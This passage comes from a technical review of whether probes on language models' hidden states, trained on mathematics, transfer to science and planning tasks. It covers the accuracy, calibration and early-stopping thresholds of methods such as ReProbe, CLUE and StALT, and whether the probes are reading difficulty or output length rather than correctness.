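In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on mathematics and tested it on three kinds of planning problem (trips, meetings and calendars) and two sets of general questions: StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts, and ScienceQA, which covers school science. The planning problems resemble logic puzzles in that a solution must satisfy several constraints at once. They presented the work at the ACL conference as *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (2026).

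ReProbe estimates the probability that an individual reasoning step is correct. It takes the hidden states from all layers at each token of the step, passes them through a small Transformer and averages over the tokens to produce the estimate. The training data came from 10,800 mathematics problems with three solutions each. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the solutions labeled each step, using the correct answer to the problem.

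The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong steps. Its chance level is the share of steps that are wrong, so a score of 0.55 is far above chance when few steps are wrong but no better than chance when 55% are. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, comparing the version of ReProbe trained on the model's own labels with the best of eight much larger verifiers that read only the text.

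| Dataset | Chance level | Best text-reading verifier | ReProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Trip planning | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Meeting planning | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Calendar planning | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| StrategyQA | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| ScienceQA | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

ReProbe finds wrong steps far more often than chance on all five datasets outside mathematics, and it beats every text-reading verifier on four of them. Such verifiers are usually trained on mathematics too, so the comparison suggests that ReProbe loses less performance than they do when the subject changes. The size of its loss is unknown because Ni and colleagues did not train a probe on planning or science for comparison. They also used samples from StrategyQA and ScienceQA to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so only the planning tasks were entirely new to the probe.

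A further experiment suggests that transfer depends on the probe's architecture. Ni and colleagues trained a linear probe on the same mathematics data, with one label per token instead of one per step. On StrategyQA and ScienceQA it did about as well as ReProbe. On meeting planning it dropped to chance, and on calendar planning it fell from 0.79 to 0.37, which is below chance. A Transformer probe trained with the same token-level labels still scored 0.77 on calendar planning, so the labels did not cause the drop. Most of the probes that Zhang and colleagues selected were linear, so their results may understate how well a more flexible probe could transfer.

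### School science and general knowledge

To test whether finding wrong steps leads to better answers, Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write ten solutions to each question and used ReProbe to choose one. On ScienceQA, four versions of ReProbe chose a correct solution 95.8% to 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.5% for majority voting and 92.7% for a random choice. On StrategyQA, ReProbe was right 88.1% to 88.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for majority voting. These are the best results for a mathematics-trained probe on general questions, although the best text-reading verifiers did about equally well.

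With Phi-4, a Microsoft model, choosing solutions with ReProbe was no more accurate than choosing them at random. Both methods were right 93.0% of the time on StrategyQA and 95.7% on ScienceQA. The Phi-4 probe read attention weights and output scores rather than hidden states, so this experiment doesn't directly repeat the one with Qwen3.

The results were mixed when Ni and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B with thinking switched on, treating each sentence of the trace as a step.

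| Method of choosing among ten traces | StrategyQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.2% | 48.3% |
| ReProbe | 51.8% | 45.9% |
| Highest probability under the model | 50.9% | 59.7% |
| At least one of the ten is right | 74.0% | 89.2% |

ReProbe did worse than chance at picking the best of ten traces for each ScienceQA question, while an untrained score based on the probabilities the model gave to its own text gained more than 11 percentage points. Yet ReProbe was better than every text-reading verifier at finding wrong steps in the same model's ScienceQA traces. A probe can evidently be good at finding wrong steps across a dataset and still fail to pick the best trace for a single question.

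The 43.2% is suspiciously low, because random guessing would get about 50% on yes-or-no questions. Many of the traces may have ended without a usable answer, for instance because they ran too long. If so, a method could gain a lot just by choosing traces that finished, and the table would be weak evidence of which method detects sound reasoning.

### CLUE and graduate-level science

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPQA, a harder science test made up of graduate-level questions. Its method ranks answers using the average hidden states of right and wrong mathematics traces. It has no weights to train, but it needs labeled traces.

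1. A reasoning model writes 32 solutions to each of a large set of problems, from AIME exams of 1983 to 2023 and from the three harder levels of MATH. A program marks the answers. The researchers then draw 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong traces at random.
2. For each trace, they record the hidden state in every layer at two points: the marker that opens the model's thinking and the marker that closes it. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change, Δ = h_end − h_start. The subtraction should remove much of what the hidden states contain about the question itself.
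3. They average the changes over the right traces to get V_right, and over the wrong traces to get V_wrong.
4. For a new trace, they compute the distance between its change and V_right, averaged over the L layers:

d = (1/L) Σ ‖Δ_l − V_right,l‖

CLUE classifies a trace by checking which of the two averages is nearer to its Δ. This is closely related to a linear probe. With one layer, the difference between the two squared distances is a weighted sum of the entries of Δ plus a constant, and the weights are proportional to V_right − V_wrong.

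CLUE ranks traces by their distance to V_right, nearest first. The ranking doesn't use V_wrong, so it depends on the overall size of the change in hidden states as well as its direction. A trace with an unusually large change will rank low even if the change points away from the wrong traces.

Liang and colleagues had three models write 64 solutions to each GPQA question: Nemotron-1.5B, from Nvidia; Polaris-4B, a small reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning; and DeepSeek-8B, a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on the output of a later version of DeepSeek-R1. They reported the accuracy of CLUE's top-ranked solution and of majority votes among its top 4, 8 and 16.

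| Method | Nemotron-1.5B | Polaris-4B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random solution | 41.9% | 55.2% | 54.9% |
| Majority vote, all 64 | 44.4% | 56.6% | 61.1% |
| CLUE, top-ranked solution | 46.5% | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| CLUE, vote among top 4 | 43.9% | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| CLUE, vote among top 8 | 47.0% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| CLUE, vote among top 16 | 44.4% | 59.6% | 62.6% |
| At least one of 64 is right | 83.8% | 88.4% | 94.9% |

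Liang and colleagues highlight Polaris-4B, where voting among the top 16 raises accuracy from 56.6% to 59.6%. They write that such transfer shows that the separation between right and wrong traces is "a fundamental property of reasoning, not domain-specific patterns."

These results do not support such a strong claim. The percentages for CLUE and for majority voting all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 198, the size of GPQA's Diamond subset, so the gain for Polaris-4B is six questions. A split that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time if CLUE corrected six answers and made none wrong, but about 15% of the time if it corrected nine and made three wrong. The Polaris-4B gain is also the largest over majority voting among the twelve CLUE results in the table. With the same top-16 vote, DeepSeek-8B gains three questions and Nemotron-1.5B gains none.

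The accuracy of the top-ranked solution tests the ranking more directly, because it involves no voting. For Polaris-4B, the top-ranked solution is right less often than a random one, 52.5% against 55.2%. For the other two models it is right more often, by 4.6 and 1.7 percentage points. The average gain over the three models is 1.2 points, while the standard error for a single model could be as large as 3.5 points. These results are compatible with either a weak signal or no signal.

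On AIME, which resembles the problems used to compute the averages, CLUE's top-ranked solution is correct more often than a random one in all six comparisons, by 7 points on average. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, and one gain of 22 points accounts for half of the total gain. The pattern is still what we would expect if much of the signal were specific to mathematics. Computing new averages from labeled GPQA traces would show whether the signal is weak on GPQA or just different from the one in mathematics, but Liang and colleagues do not report this test.

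A low-ranked trace can be useful in a vote, which complicates the comparison between the top-ranked trace and a vote among the top 16. Keeping 16 of 64 traces changes the winner only on questions where the vote is fairly close. A random subset of 16 would also change some winners, sometimes for the better. The average result over many random subsets would therefore be a better baseline for the top-16 vote than the vote over all 64.

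Evidence from within mathematics also counts against a universal property. On AIME 2024, Liang and colleagues found that ranking by CLUE gave little or no gain over majority voting for two models that had learned by imitating worked solutions. They attribute this to such training not giving explicit feedback on wrong answers. But five of the six models that Zhang and colleagues studied also learned by imitation, and trained probes predicted correctness well for most of them. Simple averages may miss information that a trained probe can use.

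### The WebInstruct result

Liang and colleagues also report results on WebInstruct-verified, a collection of questions on subjects including physics, law, finance and the humanities. They computed new averages from solutions to 5,000 of these questions and tested them on another 1,000. They present the results as generalization beyond mathematics, but this is not a test of transfer because both sets of questions come from the same dataset.

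CLUE classified 60.4% of Nemotron-1.5B's solutions correctly and 59.2% of Polaris-4B's. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model asked to judge the solutions without seeing the true answers, classified 54.0% and 48.1% correctly.

Whether 60% is good depends on how many solutions were correct. The results table lists 1,263 and 2,737 for Nemotron-1.5B and 1,584 and 2,024 for Polaris-4B, which are most likely the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If so, calling every solution incorrect would be right 68.4% of the time for Nemotron-1.5B, well above CLUE's 60.4%, and 56.1% of the time for Polaris-4B, three points below CLUE.

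CLUE may still have found some signal. Its averages came from separate groups of right and wrong traces, so it has no built-in preference for the more common label. Such a classifier can beat chance on both groups and still be less accurate overall than always predicting the more common label. The shares of right and wrong solutions it recognized would show whether this happened, but Liang and colleagues report both only for AIME and give just overall accuracy for WebInstruct. Even if CLUE did beat chance on both groups, accuracy of about 60% with averages taken from the target dataset itself suggests a weak signal, which would leave little for a mathematics-trained probe to detect.

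### How much signal do science questions offer?

A method that needs no labels can help here, because its score on a new subject can't suffer from a mismatch with training data. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far a model's hidden states move from one token to the next. Their statistic, StALT, is

StALT = (1 / (T − 1)) Σ_t Σ_l W[t, l] · ‖h[t, l] − h[t−1, l]‖

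where h[t, l] is the hidden state at token t in layer l, and T is the number of tokens. For each token, the weights W add up to 1 and favor the layers that changed the hidden state most compared with the layer below. A higher value tends to go with a right answer. Because StALT has no trained weights, applying it to science is not a transfer test, but it indicates how the available signal varies between subjects.

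MMLU-Pro, one of the test sets, is a large collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The researchers divided it into a STEM part, covering science, engineering and mathematics, and a non-STEM part that includes law, history and psychology. The table gives AUCs for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, in that order. The last column gives the AUCs for predicting correctness from output length alone, with shorter outputs predicted to be right.

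| Dataset | StALT | Output length |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.84, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.83, 0.83 |
| MATH-500 | 0.78, 0.69, 0.74 | 0.78, 0.71, 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro, STEM | 0.80, 0.79, 0.77 | 0.78, 0.74, 0.73 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.60, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.59, 0.66, 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro, non-STEM | 0.69, 0.68, 0.70 | 0.69, 0.68, 0.68 |

StALT does about as well on the STEM questions as on mathematics, so the move from mathematics to science does not by itself weaken the signal. It does worse on GPQA-Diamond and on the non-STEM questions. Within MMLU-Pro, the gap between right and wrong traces is widest in subjects such as mathematics and physics and much narrower in history and law. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that StALT reflects multi-step reasoning and weakens when the right answer depends more on recalling facts. That would make sense for correctness probes too, because a model that gets a fact wrong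 may still reason correctly from it, and its hidden states could then look much like those of a successful trace.

This account fits other models less well. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, StALT scores 0.60 on GPQA-Diamond, 0.53 on the STEM questions and 0.56 on the non-STEM ones, while output length scores between 0.72 and 0.77 on all three. Those traces therefore contain information about correctness that StALT does not capture, so a low StALT score does not show that a trained probe would fail.

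Thinking mode also affects StALT differently on science questions than on mathematics. On a set of mathematics problems with whole-number answers, switching on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised both its accuracy and its average StALT. On GPQA-Diamond, it raised accuracy substantially but lowered StALT. Furuya and Tanimura think this is because the longer science traces contain many tokens that recall facts and compare options, which lower the average. Someone who had learned from mathematics that a higher StALT means better reasoning would wrongly conclude that Qwen3-4B reasons better on GPQA-Diamond with thinking mode off.

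### Checking answers without labels

Choosing among several answers to a science question does not require transferring a probe. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace after three quarters of its length, had the model write the rest again and checked whether it reached the same answer. The model reproduced right answers more often than wrong ones. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems, the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones.

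This method scores each answer without labels, hidden states or training data, so it has no source dataset that could differ from the target. Iwase and colleagues measured its within-problem AUC, which averaged about 0.65 on the science problems and 0.69 on AIME 2025 across five models. The AUC ranged from 0.72 for the largest model to 0.54, barely above chance, for a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

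The researchers then gave reproduced answers more weight in a majority vote. Across science and mathematics, the weighted vote typically needed less than a quarter as many tokens, including the rewritten ones, to reach the accuracy at which ordinary voting levels off. A hidden-state probe is still more efficient for any single trace, since it adds almost no computation and can run while the model is writing. But for choosing among many science answers, a mathematics-trained probe has to outperform both ordinary voting and the weighted vote, and neither Ni and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues compared their probes with the weighted vote.

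## Can the probe's probabilities and stopping threshold be reused on a new dataset?

A probe's probabilities and stopping threshold often can't be reused on a new dataset. The probe can still rank answers well while its probabilities are far off, and a threshold chosen on the old dataset then stops the model too early or too late. Rescaling the probabilities using labeled examples from the new dataset can often correct them, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

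### Calibration on a new dataset

With the 8B Llama model, the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH has an AUC of 0.76 on AIME, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on AIME. The probe trained on KnowLogic has an AUC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.31 on AIME. The table gives the ECE for every pairing. The figures for probes trained on the target dataset come from a table that lists each model separately, so the comparison is sound for all six models.

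| Tested on | Trained on | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | MATH | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | KnowLogic | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| MATH | MATH | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
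| MATH | KnowLogic | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| AIME | AIME | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| AIME | GSM8K | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AIME | MATH | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| AIME | KnowLogic | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| KnowLogic | KnowLogic | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| KnowLogic | GSM8K | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
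| KnowLogic | MATH | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

When probes are transferred between GSM8K and MATH, the ECE is 0.04 to 0.08 for the 8B model and 0.03 to 0.10 for the other four fine-tuned models. On AIME, 15 of the 18 transferred probes have an ECE of 0.10 or more. Probes trained on AIME also have an ECE of 0.08 to 0.14 there, so transfer is not the only cause. AIME has so few test answers that the share of correct answers in each bin is noisy, which by itself raises the ECE.

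A probe can rank answers about equally well on two datasets but be much worse calibrated on one of them. The 1.5B model's KnowLogic probe has almost the same AUC on GSM8K (0.67) and AIME (0.68), but its ECE is 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.05 on AIME. Only 21% of its training examples were correct, so it gives low probabilities, which fit AIME (26% correct) but not GSM8K (64%).

### The effect of a new base rate

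The effect of a change in base rate can be calculated. Odds are the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. For an answer with probe score s, Bayes' rule gives

odds(right | s) = [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] · [P(right) / P(wrong)]

The first factor measures how much more common the score is among right answers than among wrong ones. The second is the base rate, written as odds. Suppose that right answers receive the same spread of scores on both datasets, and so do wrong answers. The first factor then stays the same, and dividing the target's equation by the source's gives

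new odds = old odds · (target base-rate odds / source base-rate odds)

In the 8B model's training data, 76.9% of the MATH answers and 35.2% of the AIME answers were right, which gives odds of 3.33 and 0.54. An answer with a probability of 0.85 on MATH has odds of 5.67. Adjusting for the lower share of right answers on AIME reduces those odds to 5.67 · 0.54 / 3.33 = 0.92, a probability of about 0.48.

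This calculation assumes that only the base rate changes and that the probe's probabilities matched the 76.9% base rate. The second assumption is doubtful, because the weighted loss treated the training data as if two thirds of the answers were right. If the calculation uses that two-thirds rate, the 0.85 becomes 0.61 instead of 0.48. The probe was still well calibrated on the MATH test set, perhaps because only about 70% of the answers there were right, as its accuracy, precision and recall imply.

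The target's base rate matters even more. At the base rate of about 12% on the 2025 test problems, the 0.85 falls to between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the source odds. A developer who used the base rate from older AIME problems would still trust the probe far too much on the 2025 problems.

### When more than the base rate changes

The formula fails for the same probe on KnowLogic. About 45% of the test answers there were right, so the formula predicts that the MATH probe will be much too confident, but its ECE is only 0.08. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average probability and the share of right answers, so the probe's average probability on KnowLogic must be between about 0.37 and 0.53. Its probabilities therefore fell by roughly as much as the share of right answers, presumably because hidden states from logic puzzles differ from those in mathematics in a way that lowers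 the probe's scores.

Correcting for the base rate would have made these probabilities worse. With source odds of 2, the formula lowers 0.45 to 0.25. A developer therefore needs some labeled target answers, as well as the target's base rate, to see whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

### Stopping early on MATH

Zhang and colleagues used the 8B model's probe to decide when to stop reasoning on MATH. The probe scored each intermediate answer in turn, and the first one above the threshold became the final answer.

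| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 88.6% | none |
| Threshold 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Threshold 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The 0.4-point loss at a threshold of 0.85 is two problems out of 500. A threshold of 0.80 gave 87.4% accuracy, while stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens. The probe therefore picks better moments to stop than a fixed count does. But its training data also came from MATH, so the experiment does not test transfer, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat it on another dataset.

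A stopping rule is also more likely to stop by mistake on harder datasets, because their traces contain more wrong answers and each one is another chance for a false stop. The 8B model averages about two wrong answers per problem on the MATH test set and about nine on the AIME test set. If each wrong answer had a 5% chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false stop would be about 10% in a trace with two wrong answers and 37% in a trace with nine. The same threshold would therefore cause many more false stops on AIME, even if the probe scored individual wrong answers the same way on both datasets.

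### Thresholds with a guarantee

One remedy is to calibrate the whole stopping rule instead of the individual probabilities. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with a statistical method called Learn then Test. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, used the same method.

1. Choose a tolerable error rate δ, such as 10%, and a small probability ε, such as 5%, that the guarantee will fail.
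2. Run the stopping rule on n labeled calibration problems with a very strict threshold, and count the k problems on which it stops at a wrong answer.
3. Compute p = P(Binomial(n, δ) ≤ k), the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were δ.
4. If p is at most ε, accept the threshold and try a looser one. At the first failure, go back to the last threshold accepted.

With probability at least 1 − ε, the chosen threshold keeps the error rate at or below δ on new problems from the same distribution as the calibration problems. The guarantee doesn't cover other distributions, and Wu and colleagues warn that calibration data must be "sufficiently similar to the actual application".

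"Thought calibration" trained linear probes on 500 questions from s1K, a collection of difficult mathematics and science questions, and used another 450 to calibrate rules for when to stop reasoning. On the remaining 50 questions, the rules cut thinking tokens by up to 60% without reducing performance. On AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, the rules for a 32B Qwen model cut thinking tokens by at most 20%. They did better than a fixed token limit on the first two datasets and about equally well on MATH-500.

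Wu and colleagues compared a probe that predicts whether the current answer is correct with one that predicts whether it matches the answer the model would give after its full reasoning. The correctness probe was overconfident on all three new datasets, while the consistency probe generally stayed within its error limits. Transfer can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the correctness probe was already overconfident on s1K. Wu and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to problems that the model never solves. A model can settle on a wrong answer, so the share of consistent answers probably depends less on difficulty than the share of correct ones does. Changes in the base rate would then affect a consistency probe less.

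### Moving a threshold set for 10% errors

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct test of a transferred threshold. They trained correctness probes on 3,000 mostly mathematical problems, used another 1,000 to set the threshold for a 10% error rate, and applied it unchanged to five benchmarks. The probes used hidden states from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as it read traces written by DeepSeek-R1, rather than from DeepSeek-R1 itself.

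They also tested an adaptive probe, whose weights change during each trace. After scoring a step, the method updates the weights as if the current answer were wrong. This lowers the scores of similar hidden states later in the trace, so a step has to differ from earlier ones to score high. One version uses the full hidden state, and the other first compresses it to 128 numbers. Each cell gives the share of reasoning steps saved, then the error rate.

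| Test set | Fixed probe | Adaptive, full | Adaptive, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as training | 38.0%, 10.5% | 47.5%, 11.0% | 41.4%, 10.3% |
| MATH-500 | 24.8%, 0.8% | 63.7%, 2.3% | 67.0%, 2.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64.3%, 27.0% | 71.5%, 30.0% | 66.5%, 21.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8%, 5.0% | 29.3%, 15.0% | 29.5%, 10.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.9%, 0.0% | 26.5%, 5.6% | 25.8%, 0.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.7%, 5.0% | 19.8%, 5.0% | 13.4%, 5.0% |

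The fixed probe's threshold is too strict on MATH-500, where it makes almost no errors but misses most of the possible savings. On GPQA-Diamond it is too loose, with an error rate of 27%. The percentages there are consistent with about 100 questions, which would give a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so chance doesn't explain the excess over 10%. The average error rate over the five benchmarks is 7.6%, which is below 10% despite the failure on GPQA-Diamond.

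Adapting the probe solves the problem on MATH-500 but not on GPQA-Diamond, where the error rate is still two to three times the target. The fixed threshold causes few errors on AIME, which is also hard, so difficulty alone can't explain the high error rate on GPQA-Diamond. The change to science and to multiple-choice questions may matter more. The AIME figures are rough, though, because one error changes them by about 5 points.

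The error rates are also somewhat too low, because Zhou and colleagues leave out problems that the model never solves and count every step after the first correct answer as correct. If the model finds the right answer, then abandons it and stops at a wrong one, that doesn't count as an error.

Their consistency probes did no better on GPQA-Diamond, where the fixed one had an error rate of 32.8%. Wu and colleagues reported a more favorable result, but the two groups used different models, training data and definitions of error. The earlier probe's training set, s1K, also has a larger share of science questions than the later one, so GPQA-Diamond may have differed less from what that probe was trained on. Training a probe to predict consistency doesn't reliably allow its threshold to be reused on a new dataset.

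### The same failure in a different task

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern with probes that detect unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing number. They checked the probe every 250 tokens, took its highest score in each trace, and set the threshold so that few answerable GSM8K questions would trigger a stop.

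With two 14-billion-parameter models, the threshold wrongly stopped 3% to 6% of answerable questions on two sets of similar problems. It wrongly stopped 31% to 41% on two less similar sets, MiP and the mathematics questions from MMLU. The probes still caught 88% to 98% of the unanswerable questions on these sets, so they could partly tell the two kinds of question apart.

Traces on MiP and MMLU tend to be longer, so there are more checks and more chances of a false stop. But the number of checks can't explain all the false stops. When Xie and colleagues used a probe restricted to a single dominant direction in the hidden states, false stops for the DeepSeek model fell from 31% on both sets to 8% on MiP and 2% on MMLU. The restricted probe still caught 85% to 87% of the unanswerable questions. The ordinary probe had apparently also learned features that were useful on GSM8K but misleading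 elsewhere.

### Probes that predict the answer itself

The best result for reusing probabilities comes from probes that predict which of four options a model will finally choose, not whether that choice is correct. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained these probes on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on GPQA-Diamond.

For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's probabilities remained well calibrated on the new dataset. Stopping at 80% confidence and taking the option the probe predicted saved half of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. One possible reason is that both datasets have four options, and none is much more common than the others. This can remain true even if the share of correct answers falls sharply. But high confidence in such a probe means the model has probably settled on an answer,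 which may still be wrong.

### What a few labeled examples can repair

The usual way to recalibrate a probe is to fit two numbers, a and b, on labeled target answers:

log-odds(new) = a · log-odds(old) + b

Changing b raises or lowers all the probabilities, and changing a spreads them out or pulls them together. The base-rate correction is the special case where a = 1 and b is the log of the ratio of the target's base-rate odds to the source's. Fitting b to labels is safer than calculating it from the base rates, because the fit also accounts for shifts like the one on KnowLogic.

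As long as a is positive, rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers or the AUC. The 8B model's KnowLogic probe has an ECE of 0.31 on AIME, but its AUC of 0.81 means that rescaling could make it useful. The same model's GSM8K probe has a lower ECE of 0.10 on KnowLogic, but its AUC there is only 0.56, so perfect recalibration would give nearly every answer a probability close to the base rate of 45%. These probabilities would be calibrated, but a rule that stops at 0.85 would almost never stop the model. To improve the ranking, a developer has to retrain the probe, which takes more labels. Boppana and colleagues fine-tuned their probes on 20 questions and found a negligible gain in accuracy.

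Correcting the probabilities can also remove much of the saving from stopping early. In the MATH-to-AIME example, with base rates of 76.9% and 35.2%, an answer needs an original score of about 0.97 before its true probability reaches 0.85. Fewer answers reach that score, so the model reasons for longer.

The number of labels needed depends on their purpose. Fifty labeled answers, each from a different problem, give a standard error of about 7 points on a base rate of 35%, which is enough to reveal a large error. A guarantee has stricter requirements. By the formula in step 3, a 10% error limit at 95% confidence requires at least 29 calibration problems with no errors, or 46 with one. A 5% limit requires at least 59 with no errors, so 50 problems are too few.

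Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, found this limit with thresholds on other signals, such as the model's confidence and the stability of its answers. With 50 calibration problems, they often could not meet strict error limits. A threshold calibrated with one model on AIME was often so conservative on other models and datasets that it wasted tokens. A threshold may not suit another model even on the same data. *TERMINATOR*, another 2026 paper on early stopping, describes retraining the probes from *Thought calibration* on s1K for four models, and the two Qwen3 models needed lower thresholds than the two Ministral models.

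Lee and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. At each step they make the model give an answer, and they measure stability as the number of times in a row it has given the same one. They start a score E at 1 and multiply it at each step by 1 + λφ, where φ is the current stability minus its recent average and λ is a weight based on earlier steps. The model stops when E reaches 1/α, for a chosen α such as 0.1. If stability has no tendency to rise above its recent average, the chance that E ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

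Across three models and four mathematics datasets, full reasoning answered 72.6% of problems correctly. The label-free rule reached 69.0% with at most 80% of the tokens and 56.7% with at most half. Under the same limits, the best threshold calibrated on 50 problems from the target dataset reached 68.3% and 54.5%. The label-free rule does about as well as local calibration. However, α limits false alarms about stability, not wrong answers. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step where an application needs a strict limit on errors, which again requires labeled examples.

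## Is the probe reading correctness, or difficulty, length and wording?

A probe can transfer between datasets by tracking difficulty, length or wording, even if it detects no errors. Controlled experiments suggest that what probes detect overlaps heavily with these cues but is not limited to them. Most of these experiments tested probes on the same kind of data they were trained on, because few transfer studies controlled for these cues.

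### A score that knows only the difficulty

Suppose half of the problems in a dataset are easy for a model, which solves them 90% of the time, and half are hard, which it solves 10% of the time. Suppose also that a score depends only on whether the problem is easy or hard, giving 1 to every answer to an easy problem and 0 to every answer to a hard one.

Now draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The chance that the right one belongs to an easy problem and the wrong one to a hard problem is 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, and the score then ranks them correctly. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. In the remaining 18% of draws the two scores are equal, and a tie counts as half:

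AUC = 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.90

The within-problem AUC is 0.5 because all answers to a problem have the same score here, so every comparison between them is a tie.

Less extreme differences in difficulty also produce high scores. If the model solves the easy half of the questions with probability p and the hard half with probability 1 − p, a probe that only separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUC of p over all answers. Rates of 80% and 20% would therefore give 0.80, close to what the 8B Llama's probes reach on GSM8K and MATH.

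The AUC over all answers is based almost entirely on comparisons between answers to different problems. With 500 problems and the same number of answers to each, fewer than one in a thousand of the right-wrong pairs in this example come from the same problem. A probe can do well in comparisons between problems by detecting real errors or by detecting difficulty, length or wording, so a high AUC doesn't show which of these it detects.

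The difficulty score would keep its 0.90 on any dataset with the same mix of problems, as long as easy and hard problems looked as they did in the source. It would fall to 0.5 on a dataset where every problem was equally hard. A competition set such as AIME lies in between, because even its easier problems are hard. So good transfer between GSM8K and MATH and weaker transfer to AIME is roughly what we would expect from a probe that tracked only difficulty.

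Even the token savings from early stopping could come from the probe reading difficulty rather than correctness. The stopping rule that Zhang and colleagues tested on MATH was about five points more accurate than stopping after a fixed number of answers. A rule based only on difficulty could also be more accurate than a fixed number, because it would stop at the first answer on easy problems and let the model finish on hard ones.

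Another of their experiments suggests that the probe picks up more than difficulty. They trained a probe to predict whether the 8B Llama's next intermediate answer would be right, using hidden states from paragraphs before the model stated that answer. The probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway, 74% near the end and 79% at the end. Difficulty could explain the early figures, since the wording of a problem partly reveals how hard it is. But a problem doesn't become easier or harder in the last twentieth of a chunk, so the final improvement probably comes from the answer itself or the working just before it.

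### Length as a baseline

Output length is an even simpler cue. In Furuya and Tanimura's tests on mathematics, ranking Qwen3 models' outputs from shortest to longest predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.83. This rule needs no training, so it transfers wherever shorter outputs are more often right.

For comparison, the 8B Llama probe trained on GSM8K has an AUC of 0.80 on MATH. The comparison is loose because the models differ and Zhang and colleagues scored intermediate answers rather than whole outputs. Still, it shows that an AUC of 0.80 is little evidence that a probe reads correctness without a length baseline for the same answers.

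### Eleven features of the text

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a text baseline on the same traces. The traces came from the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, run with thinking switched on, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. About nine tenths of the problems were from DeepMath-103K, limited to those rated 7 or higher for difficulty, and the rest were from the two hardest levels of MATH. Each model produced 144,000 traces, with at least four per problem, and 80% of the 4B model's traces and 83% of the 8B model's were correct.

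Their main probe, which they call the confidence probe, works in three stages.

1. It divides the trace into steps of at least 400 tokens.
2. It takes the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 at one token in each step.
3. A small Transformer with about 16 million parameters processes the sequence and estimates the probability that the final answer is right.

The text baseline is a set of decision trees that predicts correctness from eleven features of the written trace, without using the model's hidden states. The features include how often the model verifies or backtracks (judged by lists of cue words), where the final answer appears, and the number of sentences. Neither the probe nor the baseline was trained on any of the test problems.

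| Predictor | AUC, 4B | AUC, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, decision trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
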